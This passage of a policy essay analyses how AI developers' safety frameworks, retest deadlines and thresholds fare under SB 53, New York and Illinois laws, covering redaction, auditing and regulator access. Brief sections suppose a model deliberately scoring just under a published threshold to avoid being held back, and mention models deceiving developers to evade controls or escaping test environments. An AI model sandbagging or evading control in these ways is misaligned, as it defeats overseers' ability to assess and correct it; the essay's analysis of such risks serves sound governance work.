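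Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". One of the changes dropped the doubling and the baseline years and referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". Zhu could catch this because both versions were public. If Google DeepMind had kept the "2x" in an internal procedure, outsiders would have had no text to compare. Still, the figures also show that readers often miss changes to public rules, so moving detail into internal procedures would remove a form of notice that already works badly.

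### Tobacco and oil companies

The best-known examples of companies knowing more than they told the public come from older industries, and Bommasani and colleagues use two of them to argue for transparency. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they emphasised uncertainty in public and funded research organisations that would call for more studies. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". Lawsuits eventually exposed the internal documents. The four largest companies settled with state and territory attorneys general in 1998, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

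Oil companies acted similarly. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, published an optimistic booklet about expanding fossil fuels. Six months earlier, a Stanford engineer had told its private task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

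Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies share these industries' motives or will follow the same path, and they note that many AI developers have published safety frameworks voluntarily. The cases also differ because the tobacco and oil companies hid findings about harm, whereas moving detail out of a public framework hides rules about what a company will do. SB 53 deals with findings more directly, by requiring summaries of risk assessments and prohibiting false statements about catastrophic risk. A company that published the opposite of what its own tests showed would be in legal trouble even if its framework were very thin.

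The histories also don't show that a disclosure law causes secrecy, because the companies were concealing research before any such law applied to them. The closest parallel is probably the first American cigarette warning, in 1966. The law required one line stating that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and the companies lobbied for that line over stronger warnings. They could comply by printing it, without disclosing what they knew about the danger. This is a good example of a legal duty that required very little disclosure, but it is weaker evidence that the duty made companies say less than before.

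### Other explanations and possible remedies

Safety frameworks were already vague before the binding duty began, which counts against blaming the law for their vagueness. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique from October 2024, complained that the company's procedure for important safety decisions was little more than leaving them to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), published just before the duty began, found that frameworks were better suited to experimenting with safety practices than to holding companies to account. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, the frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, and a company that never published a threshold cannot have moved it out of public view.

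Competition can also explain much of the weakening. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one lab lowers its standards, the others face market incentives to follow. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic said it loosened its policy in February 2026 because some commitments only make sense if competitors match them. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. His main complaint was that rigid commitments distorted the company's work. The policy would have required a very costly pause if Anthropic had declared that a model crossed certain thresholds, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed them.

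This is strong evidence against treating the law as the only cause, and probably against treating it as the main one in Anthropic's case, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Karnofsky's account supports part of the mechanism, because it describes a precise public rule becoming so burdensome that its author wanted to drop it. SB 53 adds a legal burden to the commercial one. Where a framework was already vague, the law might also discourage the company from making it more precise. The detail would then be omitted from the framework rather than moved out of it.

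Companies also have reasons to be precise. A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment for which outsiders should hold the company accountable. A precise promise can win over customers and recruits who would ignore a vague one. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it would make developers publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks, with monetary penalties for violations. A company that expects to keep its promises might welcome a law that makes them more believable. But the company could gain much of that trust without giving the public anything to check, by showing a large customer the 14-day deadline under a confidentiality agreement and telling recruits about it once they join.

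A more promising reply is that legislators can require the missing detail. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed making developers disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold and document what they did in response. Gallagher would go further and have an independent body write the standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American company accounts. Gallagher argues that auditors alone would not help much, because a company can write itself rules that are easy to pass. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites for the opposing view, thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

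Requiring companies to publish specific details would not remove the incentive either. A company that had to publish a retest deadline might publish 60 days while still aiming for 14 internally. Readers could at least see the 60-day deadline and ask why it was so long.

### What the argument predicts

If the relocation argument is right, numbers, deadlines and named decision-makers should disappear from published frameworks around the time the adherence duty begins, while internal procedures stay as detailed or become more so. The change might start before 1 January 2026, because lawyers could read the final bill in September 2025. It should also be larger at companies the duty covers than at smaller developers, which are exempt.

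Zhu's figures allow a rough first check of this argument. In three revisions completed before 1 January 2026, 78 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. In five completed afterwards, 72 percent did. The share did not rise, but eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect either way. The figures also count weakened commitments rather than lost numbers.

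The kind of detail that companies remove would better show whether they are responding to competition or legal risk. Competition should lead them to drop promises that are expensive to keep, such as a promise to pause development, even if the wording is vague. Legal risk should also lead them to drop precise promises that cost little, such as a 14-day retest, because staff can easily break them by accident. Competition would not easily explain a framework that lost its deadlines but kept its costly promises.

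The prediction about internal procedures is much harder to check, since outsiders would need a leak, a lawsuit or an audit to read them. But the argument depends on it, because a company that also deleted the 14-day deadline from its internal procedure would have abandoned the deadline rather than moved it out of public view.

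## The argument for keeping operative detail in internal procedures

A company may have good reasons to keep the 14-day deadline in its internal procedure. Staff need exact rules, those rules change often, some would help attackers if published, and people may write more honestly for colleagues than for the public. If these reasons hold, outsiders lose little by not seeing the deadline and might even be safer.

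### Support from companies and policy analysts

Companies mostly make a related argument about what the law should prescribe. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic welcomed the flexibility that SB 53 leaves developers and asked for a federal law that would show the public how companies manage risk without locking in technical approaches that may stop making sense. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI called for legal frameworks and institutions that can adapt as the technology advances. CSIS inferred from the light-touch texts it compared that companies want to keep making decisions that suit their own products and business models. It added that this need not mean they want to minimise safety.

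Policy analysts who distrust detailed regulation make a similar case. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047 according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, would give private organisations a larger role. Ball (2025) proposed that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that opt in. In return, developers would receive protection from tort liability, meaning lawsuits for harm, when customers misuse their models. That would remove one of the reasons lawyers have for keeping promises vague. (Ball made the proposal before OpenAI hired him to lead a new policy team, a move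 that Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, reported in June.)

These are good arguments against letting the state write the rules, but they don't show that a company should withhold the rules it writes for itself. A law could let the company choose 14 days, 60 days or no deadline, and still require it to publish the choice. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues describes SB 53 as roughly this kind of bargain. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and to disclose the evidence behind it.

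Anthropic's position is also hard to cite in favour of thin frameworks. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, Anthropic said the law should require more detail about developers' tests, evaluations and mitigations. It added that sharing such work, as it had done with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, "strengthens rather than weakens" it. Martinez reports that the Forum advises keeping proprietary test data private, but that advice is too narrow to justify keeping deadlines private. The argument for doing so has to rest on what publishing a deadline would change inside the company, or what an attacker could do with it.

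### Exact rules for staff

If a model breaks into 33 of the 50 practice networks in a test, a one-page internal procedure can list which safeguards the engineer on duty should add, which script reruns the test and whom to phone. A public framework is harder to keep that exact, because lawyers will check it for promises the company might break.

Some wording in the policies that METR collected would be of little use to the engineer. xAI describes thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize". Amazon promises that its development team will apply "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a critical threshold. Both phrases come from policies written before SB 53 took effect, so the adherence duty can't be the only reason for such hedging.

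Supporters of this argument worry that if a company had to publish its working manual, its lawyers would edit the manual too. The engineer would then read "retest promptly" instead of "retest by day 14", and colleagues might use the model for longer with safeguards that nobody had checked. On this view, companies would have to accept a thin public framework to keep the internal one precise. Supporters agree with much of what the critics say about how lawyers behave, but dispute whether the result is bad.

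This argument is convincing as a reason to have two documents, but much less so as a reason to leave any particular detail out of the public one. The company could copy the 14 days into its framework and leave the script and phone numbers in the manual, without making the manual any less exact. The danger is greater under the protocols reading of SB 53, because the company would have to post the manual itself, subject to redaction.

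Copying the deadline into the public framework could still slow the work. Because the number would be public, a lawyer may want the company to promise 30 days instead of 14, and staff who know about the 30 days may stop hurrying. Managers could prevent this by keeping 14 days as the internal target and treating the public deadline as an outer limit. That takes some discipline, but so does following an unpublished rule, and outsiders can rarely check whether staff follow one.

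### Rules that change quickly

Tests of AI models become less useful as the models improve. If the company's next model breaks into 49 of the 50 networks and its successor breaks into all 50, the test can no longer distinguish between them. The safety team will need harder networks and a new threshold, perhaps 10 out of 40. If the threshold is in an internal procedure, the team can change it in an afternoon. If it is in the published framework, the change is probably material, and the company must publish the new version with a justification.

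An outdated public rule could even reduce safety, because staff might have to either spend a week running a useless test or skip it and breach the framework. Microsoft gives a similar reason in its published framework for using qualitative thresholds, which it says offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the understanding of risk assessment is still developing.

But SB 53's 30-day period begins when the company makes the change, and the company doesn't need permission or have to give advance notice. It could replace the test on Monday, run the new one on Tuesday and publish the revised framework four weeks later. The safety team would lose no time. Someone would have to write a justification, but "our models now solve every network, so we built harder ones" is easy to write.

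A cautious lawyer might still object that the website would show an abandoned rule for up to 30 days, and that the Act does not clearly settle which version binds the company in the meantime. If the lawyer insisted on publishing first, the company could post the new text on its website the same day. A team that changed its tests every week would have a more serious complaint, because it would have to write many justifications, though it could group several changes into one notice.

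Many urgent changes need no notice. A company that has promised to retest "within 14 days" still keeps that promise if it decides 14 days is too slow and starts retesting within seven. The duty to publish matters mainly when a company loosens or replaces a rule.

Some details also go out of date faster than others. A test and its passing score may last for only one or two models, but a retest deadline or a rule that the head of security approves releases could last for years. A company that extends the retest deadline on day 13 of a hold is probably trying to avoid missing it. Readers would have good reason to want to know about that change, even 30 days late.

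The speed argument therefore does little to justify leaving the 14 days out under SB 53. It would have more force against a law that required approval before each change. It is also relevant to Newsom's proposal for baseline state standards, because a company cannot quickly change a state's standard. If California required a particular test and the test became outdated, Bailey's point about prescriptive rules would apply directly.

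### Details that would help an attacker

Security is the most persuasive reason to keep at least some details secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on developers, accepts that many details relevant to safety and security are "legitimately confidential". The number of suspicious requests that gets a customer banned is probably one of them.

Disclosing which machines hold the model's weights and how quickly the security team responds to an alarm could help a thief steal them. Publishing the 50 practice networks would spoil the test, because a competitor could train a model on them and report an inflated score.

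A model could conceivably exploit a published threshold too. If its training data contained the rule about 30 networks, a model trying to avoid being held back might stop at 29. It could deliberately do badly without knowing the number, but knowing it might help make the result believable. An unpublished threshold would have the same problem if the company's models could read its internal files.

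The harm from disclosure depends on the kind of detail and how precisely the company states it. The table sorts invented examples by both.

| Kind of detail | Disclosure could do real harm | Disclosure would probably do little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | The number of suspicious requests that triggers a ban | The kinds of misuse the company monitors |
| Security of model weights | Where the weights are, who has access and how the alarms work | The class of attacker the defences should stop |
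| Dangerous-capability tests | The 50 networks and their solutions | What the test measures and how many networks it has |
| Thresholds | A description so exact that it reveals the test's contents | A score of 30 out of 50 |
| Deadlines | How long staff take to respond to a break-in | The 14-day limit for a retest |
| Decision rights | The approvers' names and phone numbers | The rule that the head of security approves releases |
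| Escalation paths | The exact signals that lead staff to call the police | Which roles hear about a problem, in what order and how soon |

Developers' behaviour supports much of the right-hand column. METR compared twelve policies in December 2025 and found that nine set capability thresholds and nine gave conditions for halting deployment. Microsoft has published four levels of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. At the lowest, the model does not respond to questions about such attacks or repeats information already public. At the highest, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or make it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop a known one. None of this would help anyone build a weapon. A numerical score reveals more about the developer's tolerance for risk, but an attacker could do little with that.

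OpenAI has also disclosed who makes some of its decisions. Its Preparedness Framework names the internal Safety Advisory Group as the body that reviews and approves its threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm. Publishing individuals' names could expose them to threats or phishing, but a job title or committee name is enough to show outsiders who is responsible.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Ball was a fellow in 2025, made a similar distinction. Its *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* proposed that developers tell the public when a model first reaches a major new capability, as measured by their own safety plans, without having to reveal how the model reached it. The developer could even stay anonymous if a government institute made the announcement.

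Escalation paths are harder to sort. Geist (2026), a law professor, recommended in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* that Canadian law require AI companies to publish their safety and escalation policies. Geist had raised the issue after the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. If a company published a very precise rule for referring users to the police, someone planning violence could use it to avoid being referred. But the company could publish who decides whether to call the police, and how quickly, without listing the phrases that prompt a review.

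The security argument hardly applies to the retest deadline. Outsiders cannot use a model the company is holding back, so a criminal gains almost nothing from knowing that the retest is due within 14 days. A deadline for responding to a break-in is different, because a thief could learn from it how long they have to copy the weights.

SB 53 already lets a company redact details where disclosure would do harm. Redacting a ban trigger hides the number from attackers but normally still shows readers that a trigger exists. The security argument therefore supports redacting the trigger, but it doesn't by itself support leaving it out of the framework entirely.

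The company's security staff might reply that a redaction shows attackers where to look, and that harmless facts can become useful in combination. This is plausible for the security of model weights, where someone who knew the alarm supplier, the staff rota and the location of the servers would have most of what they needed to plan a theft. It is hard to imagine a retest deadline and a job title helping an attacker in the same way.

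### Frank risk assessments

The argument from candour is that people write more frankly when they don't expect their words to be published. Suppose a safety researcher thinks the new safeguards would stop a beginner but that a skilled hacker would get past them within a day. In a memo to colleagues, she might say exactly that. If she expected the memo to appear on the company's website, she might write that the safeguards "substantially reduce risk". An executive who saw only the second version could release a model that they would have held back after reading the first.

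Other fields limit disclosure to encourage people to speak candidly about problems. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system in which American pilots and other aviation workers report safety problems, including their own mistakes. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. Many American states also protect hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors from disclosure to patients' lawyers. Courts do not always accept the argument for confidentiality. In 1990, the US Supreme Court refused to give a university a special privilege to withhold confidential tenure reviews from a discrimination investigation, and it doubted that disclosure would make academics much less candid.

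The closest evidence from an AI developer is Karnofsky's description of the pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models had not crossed certain thresholds. But that pressure came from the pause that would have followed. An unpublished rule requiring the same pause would create much the same pressure, unless managers could waive it more easily. Assessors might then be more honest, but under a weaker rule.

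Candour is also a better reason to keep assessments confidential than to keep rules confidential. The researcher needs some courage to write that the safeguards will fail, but not to write a rule such as "retest within 14 days". In aviation, pilots can confidentially report falling asleep in the cockpit, while the legal limits on their working hours are public.

SB 53 lets developers keep their full assessments private, because it requires them to publish only summaries. The researcher's full memo can stay internal, though the truthfulness duty limits how far the summary can depart from it. If the researcher estimates in the memo that a skilled hacker could defeat the safeguards in one day, and the company publicly calls them robust, the attorney general could argue that the public statement is misleading.

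The candour argument has a problem even when the memo stays unpublished. The memo would be excellent evidence in a lawsuit, so a nervous lawyer might ask the researcher to telephone next time instead of writing. Confidentiality can make staff more willing to speak plainly, but it cannot guarantee that no outsider will ever read what they wrote. Frankness also does little good unless managers act on it. Tobacco executives' frankness in private, for example, did not make their customers safer.

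### How to tell whether the position is right

If the argument for internal detail is right, a company's procedures will be more exact than its public framework. An auditor checking a published promise to add "appropriate safeguards" should find a list of safeguards, a deadline and someone with authority to stop the release. The engineers who run the tests should know these rules or at least know where to find them. They should also follow the rules under commercial pressure, for example by finishing a retest while a competitor launches a similar model.

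Exact internal procedures alone would not settle the dispute with the critics, because the relocation argument also implies that the detail survives inside the company. How managers act under pressure would be better evidence. If they regularly waive the 14-day deadline when a launch is at stake, the internal rule is a poor substitute for a public one, however precise it is.

Outsiders can check which details are missing from the published frameworks. If security is the main reason for withholding details, outsiders would expect companies to keep ban triggers and the location of their weights private but still publish retest deadlines and the approver's job title. If speed is the main reason, test scores should be missing more often than deadlines. A framework that describes its safeguards at length but omits who must act and by when would need a different explanation. The company's lawyers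 may have wanted those details removed, or the company may never have decided them.

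## The argument for a public summary with the full text open to regulators and auditors

Another option for the company with the 50 practice networks is to publish only a general sentence about retesting and show its internal procedure, including the 14-day deadline, to a government official or an outside auditor. The official or auditor could compare the deadline with the test logs and see that the retest ran 16 days late. The public would never learn the deadline, but it might learn that the company had broken one of its own rules. The engineers would keep their exact manual, and attackers would get no help from it.

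This compromise depends heavily on the regulators and auditors who read the full text. They have to obtain it, understand it, compare it with what staff did, and be able to act on any mismatch. On paper, Europe's rules go furthest towards making this possible, and the American state laws leave larger gaps.

### Trust but verify

Ziosi and colleagues defend a version of the compromise. They argue that regulating AI early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. They propose pairing SB 53's trust-based approach to companies with verification by government bodies.

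A thin public framework does less harm if verification works. An official who can read the company's files can discover a late retest even if the public text doesn't specify when retests are due. A journalist who has the whole rule still couldn't detect the delay, because they can't see when the team ran the test.

SB 53, however, relies much more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues partly agree, since they want California to get better at evaluating AI systems and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

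### What officials can read

The table compares the four regimes for a developer that keeps its retest deadline in an internal procedure.

| Regime | What officials receive routinely | Who else can obtain the internal procedure, and how |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice and AI Act | The full framework, unredacted, with each update | The European Commission, by requesting it |
| California | Summaries of assessments of risk from internal use, and incident reports | The attorney general, by subpoena during an investigation |
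| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Probably the attorney general, in an investigation, and perhaps the new AI office, depending on its regulations |
| Illinois, with audits from 2028 | Much the same as California, plus a redacted audit report | The auditor, and probably the attorney general in an investigation |

The European AI Office has the strongest position. Signatories to the code give it their full frameworks even if the public gets only a summary, such as the one OpenAI has published. Article 91 of the AI Act also lets the Commission request any further information it needs to assess a provider's compliance. Article 92 lets it, in some circumstances, evaluate the model itself, bring in independent experts and ask for access to the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer. If the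 invented company's framework referred to a Cyber Release Plan, the Commission could ask for the plan and for the dates of both tests.

Regulators would still have to think of asking for a particular procedure. If a framework never mentions a retest deadline, they have no particular reason to ask about one, though they could avoid this problem by requesting every internal procedure that implements the framework.

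California's Office of Emergency Services receives much less. A developer sends the office only a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, and writes the summary itself. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's alert, overstates this duty when it says developers must "share their catastrophic risk assessments". The late retest concerns internal use, because staff kept using the model during the hold. The company could still summarise its assessment in a paragraph that mentions neither the 14-day deadline nor the 30-day wait. The Act gives the office no express power to ask for the rest.

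The attorney general can demand more, because California's Government Code allows the head of a state department to subpoena documents during an investigation, before filing any lawsuit. A company that refuses has to argue its case in court. An attorney general who subpoenaed the internal procedure would probably get it, but would need some reason to start investigating. A thin framework is unlikely to provide one, though an employee's report might. The attorney general also can't fill the gap with regulations. An earlier draft of the law would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but late amendments removed even that narrow power, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

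In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division read a developer's safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. The March 2026 amendments repealed and replaced the whole article containing that version, according to the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and appear to have removed the right to read the protocol. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three state laws, lists only two kinds of report that developers must submit to officials, covering assessments of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, an entry in a bill tracker, New York receives a confidential quarterly summary of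 internal risk assessments.

But the amendments did not simply copy California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that they kept several important provisions of the original. The New York State Senate's official text requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each listed matter, while California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Wiley's alert treated the two states' framework language as the same, but a court could easily read New York's as more demanding. New York seems to have given up some private access for officials while requiring a fuller public document.

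Its regulator may also be the most capable of the three. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Department of Financial Services, which will house the new AI office, has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. The department's cybersecurity rules require banks, insurers and other licensed firms to keep written security policies and hand them over when the department asks. In 2020 its examiners found that the mortgage lender Residential Mortgage Services had not reported a breach from the previous year, and the lender later paid a $1.5 million penalty. The AI office could write similar access rules for safety procedures if its rulemaking power extends that far.

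### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only state that will require AI developers to undergo an outside audit. The yearly audit covers compliance with the section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor's right to all "reasonably necessary" materials should extend to the internal procedure and the test logs.

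The developer may set security rules for the visit, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises, forbidding copying and restricting note-taking. These rules are reasonable for a document that describes where the model weights are, but they would inconvenience someone comparing several hundred retest dates with their deadlines. Capitol News Illinois reported that lawmakers amended the audit provisions to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. The changes clarified the auditor's qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. Lawmakers also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

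The auditor's report must describe and explain any material deviation from the law's requirements and recommend improvements. It must also describe the audit's methods, list the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It sends the same copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency.

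If those officials request the report, the Act entitles them to see it "with redactions". DLA Piper conclude that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. The drafters apparently thought officials might still obtain one, because the Act exempts from public records requests any unredacted version "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general. A developer might provide one voluntarily, or the attorney general might obtain one in an investigation, since the Act preserves remedies under other laws.

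Supporters of the compromise want the state to see everything so that the public can safely see less. Illinois departs from this plan because the state will routinely see the same redacted report as the public, and only a private firm hired by the developer will see everything.

The developer also makes the redactions, on the same grounds as in California. A paragraph about a late retest should rarely qualify for redaction, but an official who doubted a redaction would have to challenge it without having read the paragraph. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five more years, so a court could at least examine it later.

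### Which text the auditor checks

The audit covers compliance with the law, so it tests a company's conduct against its "published commitments" (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), not against its internal procedure.

Suppose the company promises in its public framework to retest a model "where the results call for it". The auditor reads the internal procedure, which sets a 14-day deadline, and sees in the logs that the team retested the model on day 30. The company has still done everything it publicly promised, so the auditor could truthfully report that it had "substantially complied" and might never mention the late retest.

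The auditor could also raise it through the report's section on internal controls, which must give "a detailed assessment" of them, including whether the senior people responsible for implementation have real authority. DLA Piper notes that the Act doesn't otherwise define internal controls. An auditor who read the phrase broadly would treat the 14-day rule as a control, then investigate and report why it had failed, while one who read it narrowly could just confirm that the company had put a senior executive in charge of the framework. Because the company chooses the auditor, it may have some say in which reading is used.

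Financial auditors face less of this uncertainty. Since 2002, American law has required many listed companies to have their controls over financial reporting audited as well as their accounts, and a national standard defines when a weakness is serious enough to report. Illinois tells AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody seems to have written a settled standard for deciding whether a missed retest is a material weakness.

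As introduced in 2025, New York's RAISE Act would have required a developer to state its requirements in enough detail for a third party "to readily ascertain" whether it had followed them, according to the New York State Senate. A promise to retest "where the results call for it" would not have met that standard. The company would have had to commit to a specific period, such as 14 days, that an auditor could check. The phrase "in detail" in New York's final text is a weaker version of the same idea, and the Illinois framework duty contains neither phrase.

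The European code reduces the problem in a different way. Signatories commit to the full framework and must record failures to follow it, so an assessor doesn't have to treat the summary as their only commitment. But if the deadline appears only in a lower-level procedure, even the full framework may not bind the company to it.

Checking compliance also doesn't show whether the rule is any good. If the company set its threshold at 49 networks out of 50, an Illinois auditor could find that it complied fully, even though the rule was reckless. The Act calls for recommendations on how the developer can better ensure compliance, but not for an opinion on the threshold. The AI Office is better placed to judge the threshold, because the European code requires signatories to justify their criteria for accepting risks. If the public can't see a threshold and the auditor has no duty to judge it, perhaps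 nobody outside the company will consider whether it is too lenient.

California is now looking at both problems. Governor Newsom's September order asked officials to study independent verification of frameworks under standards "determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization", according to the State of California. That would let the verifier decide which standards are adequate. The governor's November recommendations go further and would require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Under the proposed state baseline, a verifier could measure a company against a rule that the company had not written.

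### Who would do the checking

Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes AI evaluators as a new class of professionals who audit systems for the companies that make them, and reports that California is grappling with the resulting conflicts of interest. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators.

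Illinois deals with the most obvious conflicts of interest. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor and decides whom to hire next year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to report what the developer would like to hear.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters a great deal who hires and pays auditors. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an arrangement in which auditors were randomly assigned to factories, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone else might repeat their measurements.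 These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories responded by polluting less. AI auditors who depend on their clients may have even more room to be lenient, because a safety culture is harder to measure than smokestack emissions.

A government could assign auditors to AI developers in the same way, or at least license auditors and remove the lenient ones. DLA Piper reports that under a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. California's new laws are more modest. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that SB 813 makes verification voluntary, and that AB 1405 regulates anyone who audits AI systems but doesn't require developers to hire them. A developer that opts in under SB 813 gets evidence that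 may help it if someone later sues over harm, but that doesn't settle the case. Newsom ordered officials to publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and to start the auditor scheme by that December.

Auditors' independence is also harder to secure in a small field. Illinois auditors must have, or have access to, people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and many of those people have worked for a developer or might like to. The careers of the Carnegie report's contributors show how much people in the field change employers. Of the 13 people who wrote it, Michael Chen now works at California's Office of Emergency Services and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of its advisers, now works at OpenAI. These moves are no reason to doubt the report, but an auditor may well hope to work soon for the company they are assessing.

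The agencies have to compete for the same people. California's office and its Illinois counterpart are mainly known for preparing for floods, fires and other emergencies, although the Illinois agency also oversees nuclear safety. Illinois can charge large developers for the cost of running its law, which should help it pay for specialists. Chen's move shows that a state office can recruit at least one specialist, but one person could not read every large developer's internal procedures closely. The shortage matters less in Illinois than it might, because the state gives its officials little material to review.

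Officials can also investigate only what they hear about. The Hugging Face hack, which Pho reported fell outside SB 53, would have given the state a good reason to ask about OpenAI's internal containment procedures. The extension of SB 53 that OpenAI requested in August could alert the state to many more problems before a model's release, but by itself it would not let officials read the procedures that had failed.

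The Illinois law might have missed the hack too, because most of its reporting categories also require actual harm. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether an escape from a test environment fits that description. Newsom's order asked for a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like the recent ones, and the November recommendations would expand incident reporting.

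### Chemical plants and food factories

American inspectors have long experience of reading safety plans that are closed to the public. From 2007 to 2023, the Department of Homeland Security ran a programme for chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. Each high-risk plant had to write a security plan covering its fences, guards, computer systems and other protections. The plans were secret, but officials reviewed each one, approved it or sent it back for more work, and later visited the plant to check whether it had done what it promised.

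Inspectors learned much on these visits that outsiders could not have known. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 34 of 69 inspected plants had not fully complied with their approved plans. Many had missed deadlines for installing promised measures, roughly as the invented company did with its retest. The department had not fined them because its officials thought helping plants comply was more productive.

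It also took the department years to reach the plants. In 2013 the GAO estimated that officials would need another seven to nine years to review a backlog of roughly 3,000 plans. Officials also knew nothing about plants that failed to come forward. That April, a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. Its owner had never told the department about the ammonium nitrate stored there. The department later sped up its reviews considerably, but Congress let the programme expire in July 2023, and the inspections stopped.

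A case from the food industry shows how much inspectors can miss without a company's internal records. State inspectors repeatedly visited a Peanut Corporation of America plant in Georgia but did not see the company's own test results. After a salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009, which investigators linked to nine deaths and more than 700 illnesses, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used a law against bioterrorism to demand the records. Those records showed that the company had shipped products after tests found salmonella in them.

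A 2011 law requires most food factories to keep a written safety plan and show it to FDA inspectors on request. The inspectors can compare the plan with the factory's records, just as a regulator would need to compare an AI developer's retest deadline with its test logs. But the inspectors don't come very often. In January 2025 the GAO reported that the FDA had not met its inspection targets since 2018, partly because it had too few investigators.

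AI regulators would have far fewer companies to visit, so a backlog of thousands is unlikely. But a single company could still keep a small team busy, because an AI developer can replace its model, tests and safeguards between yearly audits, while a food factory may use the same oven for ten years.

The older programmes also dealt with a problem that AI regulators will face if they gain better access. Once an official can penalise a company for breaking its internal rules, the company's lawyers have a reason to make those rules vague as well. A company that has already removed a 14-day deadline from its public framework could remove it from the internal procedure too, so that new staff learn of it only from the head of testing. The Department of Homeland Security could refuse to approve a vague security plan. The FDA's rules require a factory to write down limits where they matter, such as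 the minimum temperature for killing bacteria, and how often staff must check them.

Illinois has no similar rule for a developer's internal procedures. If an auditor criticises the company for retesting on day 30, the company could hire more testers before the next audit. It could also delete the 14-day deadline from the procedure, and the next auditor would have no missed deadline to report.

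## What Anthropic's and OpenAI's paired documents show

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish two overlapping safety documents. One is a compliance document, written to satisfy SB 53 and similar laws, and the company has to follow it. The other is a voluntary policy that the company started before those laws existed. Readers can compare the two and see which thresholds, deadlines and sign-off rules each company was willing to put under the adherence duty. (The truthfulness duty covers both documents. If either company lied in its voluntary policy about how it manages catastrophic risk, California could still sue.)

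### Why Anthropic has two documents

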